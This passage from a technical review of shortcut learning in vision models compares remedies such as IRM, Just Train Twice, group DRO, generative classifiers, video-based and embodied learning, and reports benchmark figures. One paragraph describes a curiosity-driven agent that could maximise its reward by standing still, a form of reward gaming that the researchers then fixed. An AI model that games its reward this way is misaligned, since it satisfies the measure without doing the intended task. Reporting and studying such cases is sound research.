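One objection to IRM is that the environments have to differ in the right way. If grass is equally common behind cows in both countries, IRM has no basis for rejecting it. Even cues that vary between countries can combine into a stable predictor. Suppose grass agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first country and 70% in the second, while a fence agrees 70% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. If the classes are equally common and the cues are independent given the label, a representation that records only how many of the two cues indicate a cow passes the test. When both do, the chance that the picture shows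 a cow is 95% in either country, and when only one does, it is 50% in either country. Only further environments could show that the representation relies on spurious cues.

A large network can also satisfy the condition while using a shortcut if it memorises the training images. Once it fits every training image almost perfectly, no other classifier w could do noticeably better in any environment.

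Specialised training methods have also had mixed results in practice. Delzer and Bender note that in independent comparisons, ordinary training sometimes matches or beats specialised methods. Bell and colleagues cite two studies in which ordinary training was surprisingly robust once its settings were well tuned.

### Looking for exceptions among the errors

Other methods try to find the minority groups without labels. Just Train Twice trains a first network briefly, assuming it will learn the shortcut before the core feature. The training images this network misclassifies are then likely to be exceptions to the shortcut, so the method trains a second network with extra copies of them. Learning from Failure also uses two networks but trains them at the same time.

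But an image can also be hard because the animal is small or the label is wrong, and the developer has to decide how long to train the first network. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested these methods without using group labels, even to choose the settings. The only improvement over ordinary training was on Waterbirds, where Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 32.9%, compared with 32.2%. On celebrity portraits, it scored 42.1%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary training. Learning from Failure did worse than ordinary training on both, with 28.9% on Waterbirds and 34.0% on the portraits. All the scores are low partly because the networks had no pretraining.

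### When there are two cues

Most of these tests involve a single known cue. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when there are several. For each image in their UrbanCars dataset, they pasted a car and another object beside it onto a background. The network has to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The backgrounds and objects also come in urban types, such as alleys and fireplugs, and country types, such as forest roads and cows.

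In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of images, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of all eight combinations of car, background and object. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls below the average for the training mix.

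| Training method | Cue labels used in training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for one pass | none | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first network trained for two passes | none | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

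The ordinary network was right 97.6% of the time on the training mix but only 28.4% of the time when both cues were misleading, which is far worse than guessing. That is a drop of 69.2 points, while the drops when only one cue was misleading add up to just 26.5 points. When one cue is misleading, the other can still point to the right answer, so a test that changes one cue at a time can greatly understate a network's reliance on shortcuts.

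Group DRO with background labels reduced the network's reliance on the background but more than doubled the drop caused by a misleading object. With object labels, the reverse happened. A likely reason is that rebalancing by background leaves the object as predictive as before. With the background less predictive, more of the training signal goes to the remaining features, and the object may be easier to learn than the car's body type.

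Labelling both cues helps, but rebalancing across both leaves much less training data. Balancing the four combinations of car and background by discarding images leaves 10% of the training set. Balancing all eight groups leaves 1%, and in the experiment this reduced average accuracy to 71.1%. Each further independent cue of the same strength would cut the remaining data by another factor of ten.

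The results for Just Train Twice depended on when the first network stopped training. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's answers agreed with the background on 82.6% of the validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The errors after one pass were therefore mostly on exceptions to the background cue, while those after two passes included more exceptions to the object cue, so neither set of errors was a good guide to both kinds of exception.

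General-purpose augmentation can also make some shortcuts worse. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, reduced the drop from a misleading object to 4.8 points but increased the drop from a misleading background to 45.0 points.

### Watermarks on cartons

Li, Evtimov and colleagues also found an overlooked cue in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the centre, usually with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton photographs in the validation set have one. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of images across all classes.

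To test whether networks relied on the watermark, the researchers built ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated, to every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across the models tested was 10.7 points. Some of the drop could be because the writing covers the object. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons, however, rose by 40 points, which is clearer evidence because covering up a carton shouldn't make it easier to recognise. Even CLIP models gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Some of them were trained on LAION, which also contains watermarked cartons.

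Targeted augmentation can remove a cue like this. The developer adds watermarks to random training images, swaps backgrounds, or repaints pictures in other styles, so that the cue no longer indicates the class. The developer must know what kind of cue to change but doesn't need to label it in each image. The researchers tried three such edits while retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50.

| Augmentation | Accuracy lost with watermark | Carton accuracy gained with watermark | Accuracy lost on repainted images | Background gap |
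|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.40 | 30 | 69.43 | 5.19 |
| Watermarks | 5.78 | 14 | 69.31 | 5.34 |
| Repainting | 25.93 | 36 | 63.99 | 5.66 |
| Background swaps | 25.01 | 36 | 68.41 | 4.67 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.18 | 10 | 61.00 | 3.82 |

Each edit reduced reliance on the cue it targeted but made at least one other measure worse. The researchers suggest that repainting and background swaps can leave the watermark intact or make it more prominent. But most of the increases are small. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so a rise from 30 to 36 points means three more carton images. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence that suppressing one cue can increase reliance on another.

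Their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the layers' predictions accordingly. On UrbanCars, when both cues were misleading, this reduced the drop in accuracy from 69.2 to 5.9 points. But the developer has to list the cues in advance and have a way to edit each one.

### Modelling the whole image

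An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label given an image, and gradient starvation can stop it from learning about the cow once grass is enough to predict the label. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the image given the label, and then uses Bayes' rule to choose the label with the largest

p(x | y) p(y)

To represent the image well, a model has to account for the legs and horns as well as the grass, even if the grass is enough to predict the label. This should preserve the training signal for learning the legs and horns, which a shortcut would otherwise remove.

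Learning a feature isn't the same as relying on it, so the core feature also has to get enough weight. Li, Kumar and Pathak studied this with linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a bell curve. If the features are independent within each class, its score for label +1 over −1 is

score = Σ 2μᵢxᵢ / σᵢ²

The average of feature i is μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, and σᵢ is its spread within a class. In their toy data, the core feature averages +1 or −1 with a spread of 0.15, so it typically contributes about 89 to the score. The shortcut equals B times the label 90% of the time and −B times the label otherwise. It contributes about 4.4 in either direction whatever the value of B, so increasing B doesn't give it more influence. In the example from Puli and colleagues, by contrast, multiplying the shortcut by 10 made the max-margin solution rely on it.

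The advantage depends on the core feature being consistent. If its spread increases to 0.6, its typical contribution falls to about 5.6, barely more than the shortcut's. In that case, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one both in and out of distribution. The formula also implies that a cue with no exceptions can get very large weight, because it may hardly vary within a class. Modelling the whole image therefore doesn't solve the problem when a collection shows cows only on grass.

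For photographs, Li, Kumar and Pathak used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a picture, they added noise to it, used the model to predict that noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest average error. For text, they used a language model that predicts a passage given its label. The table compares these classifiers with ordinary training and with the best of three other remedies, none of which used labels for the cue.

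| Test | Ordinary training | Best other remedy | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Celebrity portraits, worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images, worst region in later years | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The researchers trained the classifiers from scratch to make the comparison fair. The Waterbirds score is still well below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got by retraining the last layer of a pretrained network on balanced images. The diffusion models also received images that a pretrained encoder had compressed. When the researchers replaced that encoder with a simple encoding fitted to each dataset, the Waterbirds score fell to 61.7%, so pretraining explains only part of the advantage.

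The text experiment is a cleaner test of the explanation because both kinds of classifier could use the same architecture. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% for the ordinary classifier, which learned the label from the text, and 61.4% for the generative classifier, which learned the text from the label. Adding the task of predicting the text without its label didn't help. The training signal from majority examples quickly vanished for the ordinary classifier but persisted for the generative one, as expected if the explanation is right. However, the generative classifier had a lower average accuracy, 79.8% compared with 91.4%.

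Generative classifiers are also slow. On the two-class image tasks, classifying each image took 200 passes through a network with 395 million weights, because the program used 100 noise samples for each label. A ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights and needs one pass. Li, Kumar and Pathak say that classifying images this way currently takes an impractical amount of computation.

### Which results can a developer trust?

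These methods rank differently on different benchmarks, which makes it hard for a developer to choose among them. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 methods. Last-layer retraining was the best on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts.

They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose similar problems should rank methods similarly. To measure how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation, they calculate

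K = log [P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ordinary model)]

K is high when reweighting the groups makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable. It was 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for the celebrity portraits, but −0.47 for NICO++. The conflicting results on Waterbirds and NICO++ may therefore mean that they test different things. A benchmark based on ImageNet backgrounds met none of the requirements, since ordinary training did about equally well on all its groups.

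Bell and colleagues suggest that developers find the benchmark whose K is closest to that of their own data, then use the method that does best on it. In their test, the chosen method was best or tied for best on five of eight datasets. The gains were about a point or less, and on one dataset the chosen method was 7.7 points worse than the best alternative. Calculating K requires group labels, so this advice helps only developers who already know the cue.

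Exceptions can also be too rare to evaluate a method. Delzer and Bender trained networks using sets of 800 training images and 200 validation images. In most sets, each minority group had only eight training images and two validation images. A network that is right half the time on a minority group has a 25% chance of getting both validation images right, so a search over many settings will easily find one that looks perfect by luck. In one case, changing the first layer of a network worked best on the validation images, but changing the sixth worked best on the test images.

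Counterfactual knowledge distillation did best in their comparison, with the highest accuracy averaged over groups on six of nine datasets. A generative model edits each image until the network changes its answer, and a teacher judges whether the class has changed. If a face still isn't smiling but the network now classifies it as smiling, the method adds the edited face to the training set with its original label. On one set of smiling faces with a misleading watermark, this raised worst-group accuracy from 1.0% to 84.4%, compared with 42.7% for group DRO.

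The comparison favoured this method, which Bender helped develop. Its teacher network was trained on balanced data, so it supplied information that the other methods lacked. Group DRO and last-layer retraining also had to correct networks that, in most cases, had already memorised the exceptions. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that last-layer retraining would probably have done better with separate images, as its developers recommend.

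### When nobody knows the cue

A program could try to discover the cue first. Delzer and Bender used Spectral Relevance Analysis, which maps the image regions that influenced each of a network's answers and groups similar maps together. This worked well when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. For the watermark on faces, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. When the cue was gender, the method gave no usable groups and often sorted the portraits by background colour instead. On tissue slides, it picked out a black bar that appeared in a few images. The background colour and the black bar may be real shortcuts too, but the researchers were looking for different ones, and a developer who didn't already know the cue would have had trouble telling which mattered.

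A human teacher could help without naming the cue, because they only need to know what a smile looks like to judge whether an edited face is smiling. But the edits have to reveal the shortcut, and someone has to judge a great many of them. The method also failed on one set of tissue slides, where average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Methods that use neither cue labels nor a teacher depend on an assumption about how shortcuts differ from core features. Error-based methods depend on the network learning the shortcut first, so they help little when it learns two shortcuts at different times. Generative classifiers do best when the core feature is more consistent than the shortcut, which may not be the case if the core feature is noisy or the shortcut has no exceptions. Li, Evtimov and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that removing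 shortcuts without any such assumption is impossible. A developer who doesn't know the cue also can't build a test of whether the assumption holds.

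## What does video from a moving viewpoint add?

A method that isn't given the cue in advance needs another way to distinguish a core feature from a shortcut. Video may offer one, because an object usually stays the same while its position, lighting and surroundings change. For example, a video of a cow walking from grass onto a road shows that the cow can appear without the grass, which a photograph of the cow on grass doesn't show. A learner can get this information without controlling the camera, such as from video recorded by a camera on someone else's head.

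### What motion can reveal

One way to use video is to treat frames recorded close together as pictures of the same thing. Contrastive learning can match two frames a few seconds apart in the way that CLIP matches images with captions, by giving them similar codes (lists of numbers). If a frame has the code q and its partner has the code k⁺, a standard loss is

loss = −log [exp(sim(q, k⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, kᵢ)/τ)]

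The sum covers all the candidate partners in the batch, sim measures the similarity of two codes, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Recording a property in the code lowers this loss if the property stays the same within pairs and differs between pairs. When a camera circles a cow, for example, the loss falls if the code records the species, but not if it records the viewpoint.

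The background often stays the same too. Suppose a batch has 512 candidate frames from 64 equally common rooms. An encoder that records nothing has to choose among all 512, which gives a loss of ln 512, or 6.2. Recording only the room narrows the choice to about nine frames and lowers the loss to 2.2. Recording only the main object, out of eight equally common kinds, leaves about 65 frames and a loss of 4.2, so the room is the more useful feature. If each kind of object appears in many rooms, recording both lowers the loss to about 0.7, so the object is still worth learning. But if each room always contains the same kind of object, recording the object as well doesn't lower the loss, because the room already identifies it.

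With a longer gap between the two frames, the background is more likely to change, but the object is also more likely to leave the picture.

Motion also shows which parts of an image belong together. A walking cow's head, legs and body move across the picture together while the grass stays still. When only the camera moves, nearby things shift more than distant ones. If the camera moves 10 centimetres sideways, a cup one metre away shifts by 5.7 degrees and a wall four metres away by 1.4 degrees. The cup therefore stands out from the wall, even if they are hard to tell apart in a single photograph.

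Learning to predict later video frames can help a network separate what things look like from how they move. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. If a cow moves slightly to the right between two frames, a program that has the first frame can describe most of the second with a few numbers for the cow's movement. Training a network to predict the second frame rewards this kind of description, though it also rewards predicting the grass accurately.

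None of these mechanisms determines what a label refers to, but they can extend one label to more images. If someone labels a cow in one frame and a program follows it onto a road, the later frames become labelled pictures of a cow without grass, which a collection that shows cows only in pastures lacks. But a passive recording can't guarantee that the camera will be running when the cow leaves the pasture, or that factors will change separately, as the theorems on learning from pairs of images require.

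### More variety in the same number of images

Testing whether any of this reduces reliance on shortcuts requires breaking a link between a cue and the label. Most studies of video instead measure general competence, such as accuracy on ordinary photographs or performance under unfamiliar conditions.

In *Improving Generalization by Mimicking the Human Visual Diet*, Madan, Li and colleagues (2022) tested unfamiliar conditions by rendering 3D rooms with controlled changes in lighting, surface material and viewpoint. The images were stills, but they imitated the variety a person sees when living among the same objects. For each factor, they made five sets of images, called domains, that shared no values of that factor. For example, they split 250 materials into five groups of 50 and assigned the materials in each group to objects at random.

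The researchers took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on images from one to four domains, and tested it on the fifth. They kept the number of training images fixed, so any improvement came from more varied images, not more of them. They repeated the experiment with photographs of objects taken from many angles, using software to alter the lighting and materials.

| Unfamiliar factor | Rendered rooms, one domain | Rendered rooms, four domains | Photographs, one domain | Photographs, four domains |
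|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85% | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| Material | 64% | 89% | 36% | 96% |
| Viewpoint | 63% | 73% | 46% | 75% |

Variety helped in every case, although new viewpoints remained difficult. But this test doesn't break a spurious correlation, because the materials in the rendered rooms were random and no material predicted a class except by chance. Failing on an unfamiliar material is a different problem from relying on a material because it usually accompanies the label.

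Another of the paper's results may involve a shortcut. Madan and colleagues built a network that processes an object and its surroundings separately and then combines them. After training on four domains, it correctly classified 98% of images with new lighting, 94% with new materials and 83% with new viewpoints. Ordinary training on the object alone reached 83%, 75% and 79%. The network also had an extra training objective, but much of the gain probably came from the surroundings, because adding a second stream for them raised a plain ResNet's accuracy on new lighting from 85% to 95%.

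The objects in these tests still had their usual surroundings, so context was a helpful cue. A network that uses the room to recognise a desk may do well here and fail when the desk is on a beach. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because the 83% and 75% for ordinary training are well below the 94% and 89% that the paper reports elsewhere for a ResNet-18 trained on four domains. The two set-ups presumably differ.

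### Exploring a simulated house

*Incorporating simulated spatial context information improves the effectiveness of contrastive learning models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used views from a continuous path. A person steered a virtual body through a furnished house, and the program recorded 102,197 images with the position and direction of each view. The baseline method, MoCo, paired two altered copies of the same image, while the researchers' version paired images taken within 0.8 metres and 12 degrees of each other.

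They then trained a classifier on top of each encoder to recognise ImageNet photographs. Pairing nearby views raised accuracy from 17.36% to 18.05%, a small gain given that the baseline's standard error was 0.36 points. The gains were larger with about 14,000 images, from 9.46% to 11.61% in the house and from 5.54% to 8.47% in an apartment. In the larger set, pairing views up to 1.6 metres and 24 degrees apart lowered accuracy below the baseline, to 16.92%. Views that far apart may show different things, and the encoder then has to discard information that distinguishes them.

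The encoder improved much more at recognising rooms. In an apartment not seen in training, a classifier built on the encoder named the room correctly 89.84% of the time, compared with 74.85% for the baseline. This fits the calculation above, in which recording the room lowers the loss more than recording the object. Such an encoder would help a robot find its way around a building, but it might not help a classifier for household objects, because it could make the room easier to use as a cue. Accuracy on ImageNet doesn't show whether that happened.

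Zhu and colleagues also found that looking around the same house more thoroughly helped. With the same amount of training, a larger set of images of the same rooms raised ImageNet accuracy from 13.44% to 18.05%. Rendering the house under nine kinds of lighting raised it further, to 20.74%. Repeated views of a few places can therefore be useful, but 20.74% is still very low for ImageNet.

### Recordings from children's heads

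Real recordings contain blur, obstructed views and long stretches where little changes. SAYCam, one of the main collections, has about 400 hours of video from three children who wore head cameras between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Emin Orhan, Brenden Lake and their colleagues trained encoders on unlabeled head-camera video to find out how much a general learning method could extract from a child's visual experience.

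Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues (2025) summarise this work in *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning*. Training on 200 hours of egocentric video worked less well than training on 10% of ImageNet. Encouraging the encoder's codes to change slowly over time helped only slightly. Recognition accuracy was 20 to 50% below people's, depending on the test. Encoders trained on such video also tended to be less focused on objects and more sensitive to backgrounds, the opposite of what one would hope for from a moving viewpoint.

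Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) similarly state in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* that earlier self-supervised methods perform much worse when trained on children's recordings than on curated image collections such as ImageNet. They suggest that camera movement, blur, hidden objects and the small number of places a child visits may be responsible.

A more recent benchmark, *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), supports this. Lin, Rust and colleagues trained a separate DINOv2 encoder on each of four image sources, using about four million images from each. They then fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's codes and measured its accuracy on ImageNet.

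| Source of the training images | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| BabyView, head-camera video from children | 52.9% |
| Ego4D, head-camera video from adults | 54.1% |
| HowTo, instructional videos | 56.0% |
| Curated collection of separate images | 71.9% |

BabyView and the curated collection had about the same number of images, so quantity doesn't explain the 19-point gap between them. Adults' recordings and instructional videos gave only slightly better results than BabyView, so the gap isn't specific to infants. Neighbouring frames often show nearly the same scene, so four million frames contain far fewer separate objects and places than four million web images. ImageNet also consists of separate photographs, which gives the curated collection an advantage.

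However, Lin and colleagues trained the encoders on single frames, one per second of video. Their results show that frames from children's recordings are a poor substitute for curated images, but not what a method could learn from the movement between frames. The researchers acknowledge that this approach discards temporal information that may be important.

The words children hear while they look at things might also serve as labels, but the speech in BabyView usually has little to do with what is in view. When Lin and colleagues trained a CLIP-like model on BabyView frames and speech, it chose correctly between two options in 53.6% of language tests, where guessing gives 50%. A model of the same design trained on curated images and captions reached 66.5%. Randomly exchanging half the captions lowered this only to 64.6%, so a model can learn despite many mismatches. Sight and speech in BabyView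 seem even more weakly linked than the images and captions in that half-shuffled set.

### Predicting one frame from another

The Zero-shot World Model that Aw and colleagues propose makes direct use of movement. It learns from pairs of frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. It receives the whole first frame, f₁, and at most 10% of the second, f₂, and has to predict all of the second:

f̂₂ = Ψ(f₁, visible patches of f₂)

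Ψ is a vision transformer trained to minimise the average squared difference between f̂₂ and the real f₂. Each frame has 1,024 patches, and the model receives only about 102 of those in the second frame. These patches mainly show how the objects and the camera have moved. They are too few to show what the objects look like, so the model has to get that from the first frame.

Once the model is trained, the researchers change its input slightly and compare its predictions. To find the outline of a cup, they shift one patch on the cup. The model predicts that the rest of the cup will move too and the table will stay put, and the program groups the moving pixels into one object. The method needs no labelled outlines, but the researchers have to design a procedure for each task.

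One version of the model was trained on 868 hours of BabyView recordings from 34 children, roughly equal to three months of waking experience. It was competitive with supervised systems at tracking points in real videos and somewhat worse than them on synthetic ones. It was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away. It rivalled several supervised systems at outlining objects but did slightly worse than SAM 2, which was trained on large numbers of human annotations. A version trained on only 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks, even when it was shown the recordings only once, in order of the child's age.

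Aw and colleagues also trained two established methods, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, on the BabyView recordings. DINOv3 is a newer version of DINOv2, and V-JEPA 2 learns to predict codes for hidden regions of a video instead of their pixels. The Zero-shot World Model tracked motion better than both. In tests of simple physical events, such as a hand pushing an object, it approached 100% accuracy in most categories. V-JEPA 2 did so when trained on its usual data, but not when trained on BabyView.

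Part of this advantage comes from how the researchers extracted the answers. DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 normally need a small extra network trained with labels for each task. To avoid labels, Aw and colleagues instead matched image regions with similar codes. When they tested their own model this way, it still did better than the other two on motion and depth, but worse than DINOv3 at outlining objects.

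Versions of the model trained with equal shares of both frames hidden performed substantially worse, which supports the idea that the model benefits from getting appearance from one frame and motion from the other.

The results suggest that the recordings don't fully explain why earlier methods performed poorly. But they don't contradict the EgoBabyVLM results, because the tasks are different. Aw and colleagues tested motion, depth, outlines and simple physics, and they say their model doesn't address how children learn categories. Someone could use the model to separate a cow from the grass, but they would still need labels to teach a classifier what a cow is, and that classifier could still learn a shortcut.

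One part of the depth test comes close to breaking a cue because it includes flipped scenes as well as upright ones. In most pictures, ground higher in the frame is further away, and turning the picture upside down reverses this. The Zero-shot World Model doesn't need that cue because it measures how far each point shifts between two views. Some of the systems it outperformed had to judge depth from a single view.

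### Newborn chicks

Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees, which they can't do with a child. Chicks imprint on a conspicuous object they see soon after hatching and tend to stay close to it. Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and their colleagues raise chicks in chambers where the only objects are images on screens. They later show the familiar object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on another, and measure where the chick spends its time.

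In *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience With Temporally Smooth Objects*, Wood and Wood (2018) used this method to test whether smooth motion matters. Chicks raised with a smoothly moving object later recognised it from new viewpoints. Chicks raised with an object that did not move smoothly were worse at telling it from other objects and at recognising it from new viewpoints.

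This is good evidence that smooth change over time helps a young animal connect different views of an object, as it does in contrastive learning from video. However, the experiment tested tolerance to changes in viewpoint, not reliance on a spurious cue. The chicks could also walk around the chamber, so they had some control over what they saw.

### Tests that break a cue

Two studies of learning from video include tests in which a familiar cue is misleading or absent. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) imitated newborn vision, which is blurry and has little colour, by training encoders first on greyish, blurred images and then gradually adding colour and detail. Throughout training, the encoders also learned to give similar codes to neighbouring video frames.

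In one experiment, the videos were filmed by circling everyday objects from ten categories. The researchers then added noise, blur and other damage to the test images. The full method scored 72.0 on an error scale where lower is better and values can exceed 100, while its three parts, used separately, scored between 84.8 and 86.9. With colour alone, the score was 84.8 when colour increased during training, 87.3 when the stages were mixed and 94.1 when colour decreased. Matching neighbouring frames also gave better results than matching crops of the same frame. These tests measure resistance to damaged images, which is useful, but they provide little evidence about shortcuts.

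The more relevant experiment used about 35,000 frames from one SAYCam child. After the staged phase, which took up the first 30% of training, the encoders continued with standard image alterations and the matching of neighbouring frames. Cai and colleagues compared them with encoders trained in the standard way on the same recordings, using conflict images like those of Geirhos and colleagues and black silhouettes, which have no texture. Both tests covered only three classes. SimCLR and DINO are two methods of self-supervised learning.

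| Encoder | Shape score, standard | Shape score, staged | Silhouettes, standard | Silhouettes, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 19.8% | 29.1% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 41.1% | 45.1% | 54.4% | 41.1% |
| DINO, transformer | 19.1% | 19.2% | 51.1% | 62.2% |
| DINO, ResNet | 19.3% | 24.0% | 46.7% | 46.7% |

The shape score resembles shape bias, but it excludes an image only if none of the compared models chose either the shape or the texture. Staged training clearly raised the score for one encoder, raised it by four to five points for two others, and barely raised it for the fourth.

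Cai and colleagues describe the preference for shape as even more pronounced on silhouettes, but the scores don't support this, since one encoder improved, one got worse and two stayed the same. Several of the scores are also poor, given that always naming the same class would score 33.3%. The test was probably very small, because all these scores are multiples of one ninetieth, which would fit each encoder classifying 30 images in each of three runs. If so, the 13-point drop for one encoder amounts to four images per run. The evidence that staged training reduces reliance on texture is therefore weak, and it doesn't separate any benefit of the video from that of the blur and missing colour.

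Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested how much an encoder relies on backgrounds, using about 3,600 hours of head-camera video from 931 people in the Ego4D dataset. They reasoned that people see detail only near the centre of their gaze, where an object often fills much of the view, while a head camera records the whole room equally sharply. They used a program to predict where the wearer was looking, cropped each frame around that point and trained an encoder to match crops from nearby moments. They compared this encoder with one trained on the full frames.

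For the test, they used versions of ImageNet photographs with either the background or the object removed. They calculated

change = accuracy on altered images − accuracy on normal images

An encoder that depends on objects should lose little accuracy when the background disappears and a lot when the object does. Crops 336 pixels wide, which cover about 39% of the original frame, came closer to this pattern than full frames did. Crops 112 pixels wide had the opposite effect, possibly because they were too small to contain whole objects.

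In another test, the classifier learned from objects filmed against seven backgrounds and had to recognise the same objects against others. Its accuracy was 30.4% with cropped training and 25.9% with full-frame training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, cropping lowered accuracy slightly, from 79.6% to 78.7%. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suspect that the background in these photographs often reveals the class, as water does for boats. An encoder that records less of the background would then lose a useful cue.

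These results show that the way a method uses video can affect how much it relies on backgrounds. They don't show that learning from video reduces this reliance more than learning from photographs, because both encoders learned from the same recordings. The classifiers on top of them also learned from labelled photographs, so some of the remaining reliance on backgrounds may come from those photographs.

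## What does acting add to watching?

A head camera records a cup on the floor only if someone has left one there. A robot that can pick up the cup can put it on the floor, on a chair or in the sink, creating combinations of object and background that a passive recording may lack. Quanta Magazine's *By Exploring Virtual Worlds, AI Learns in New Ways* describes this as the difference between observing a possible relationship and making it happen by experiment.

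Suppose a robot sees equal numbers of cups and shoes in a home where 95% of the cups are on tables and 95% of the shoes are on the floor. The rule "table means cup, floor means shoe" is then right 95% of the time. Now the robot starts moving the objects, each time choosing the table or the floor at random with equal probability.

| What the robot places at random | Cups on tables | Shoes on tables | Accuracy of the rule |
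|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Cups | 50% | 5% | 72.5% |
| Cups and shoes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Moving only the cups still leaves the background informative. Shoes are still rare on tables, so an object on a table is a cup 91% of the time. The background becomes uninformative only when the same share of each class is on tables, the same condition that applied to pooled photographs.

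A robot that acts can also collect exceptions faster. A passive observer in this home has to see about 2,000 cups to find 100 on the floor, while the robot only has to place 100 there. Because the robot moves each cup itself, one label covers the images from before and after the move.

The robot doesn't have to replace all the passive data either. If it places both classes at random and adds its images to an equal number of passive ones, 27.5% of the combined images are exceptions. Le and colleagues found with Waterbirds that an increase of about that size can make a network much better at recognising the exceptions.

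### Varying the right factor

These benefits depend on the robot varying the factor behind the spurious correlation. A robot rewarded for tidying will put every cup on a table, which removes the few examples of cups elsewhere in the home. A robot that carries cups from room to room but always sets them on tables will see them in new lighting and against new walls, but tables will still predict cups in its data.

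A curiosity reward, given for finding unfamiliar things, doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose the right views. Du, Gan and Isola (2021), in *Curious Representation Learning for Embodied Intelligence*, trained an encoder by contrastive learning on views from simulated homes and rewarded an agent for finding views on which the encoder's loss was high. The agent could maximise this reward by standing still, because the loss is high when all the frames are identical and the encoder can't distinguish the matching ones. The researchers fixed this by rewarding only views for which the encoder produced dissimilar codes for two altered copies of the same frame.

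The new reward led the agent to explore more of each home than random movement did. To test whether better exploration produced a better encoder, Du and colleagues used each encoder in a new agent that had to navigate. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit, the encoder trained on the rewarded agent's exploration scored 0.119 at finding objects, compared with 0.076 for one trained on random exploration. At reaching a place shown in a picture, the scores were 0.219 and 0.195. Choosing views helped a little, but the agent could only move and look around, so it could not move objects, for example by putting a cup on the floor.

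### The active and passive kittens

Unlike a passive observer, an agent that acts can choose what it sees and knows which of its movements produced each change. An experimenter can separate these two advantages by showing a passive learner everything that the active one saw.

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested what acting adds to watching in a kitten experiment that *Rediscovering Richard Held* calls iconic. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lighted carousel. One kitten walked freely, and a mechanism moved the other in the same way, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. The active kittens later reached out their paws towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects, and distinguished the shallow side of a visual cliff from the apparent drop. The passive kittens failed these tests.

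People often cite the kitten experiment as evidence about learning in general. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) write in *Position*, a call for more research on embodied AI, that it shows the vital role of interaction in shaping cognitive abilities. But every test in the experiment measured a movement or reflex guided by vision. None required a kitten to recognise an object, and none separated an object from its usual background.

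*Where Is the Action in Perception?* points out that the passive kittens may have had the same visual experience as the active ones and lacked only the chance to learn which movements went with it. They may also have paid less attention. A later replication added a condition meant to raise attention, in which a kitten controlled the movement of its own cart.

Because both kittens saw the same things, the active one could not benefit from collecting better data, which is the advantage of acting that matters most for avoiding shortcuts. The experiment shows that feedback from one's own movements matters for guiding movement, but it doesn't test whether an animal that rearranges its surroundings learns to ignore misleading cues.

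### Agents in rooms and grids

Experiments with simulated agents come closer, because they test new combinations of familiar things. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The agent saw a simulated 3D room from its own viewpoint, received short written instructions, and had 26 actions for moving, looking and handling objects.

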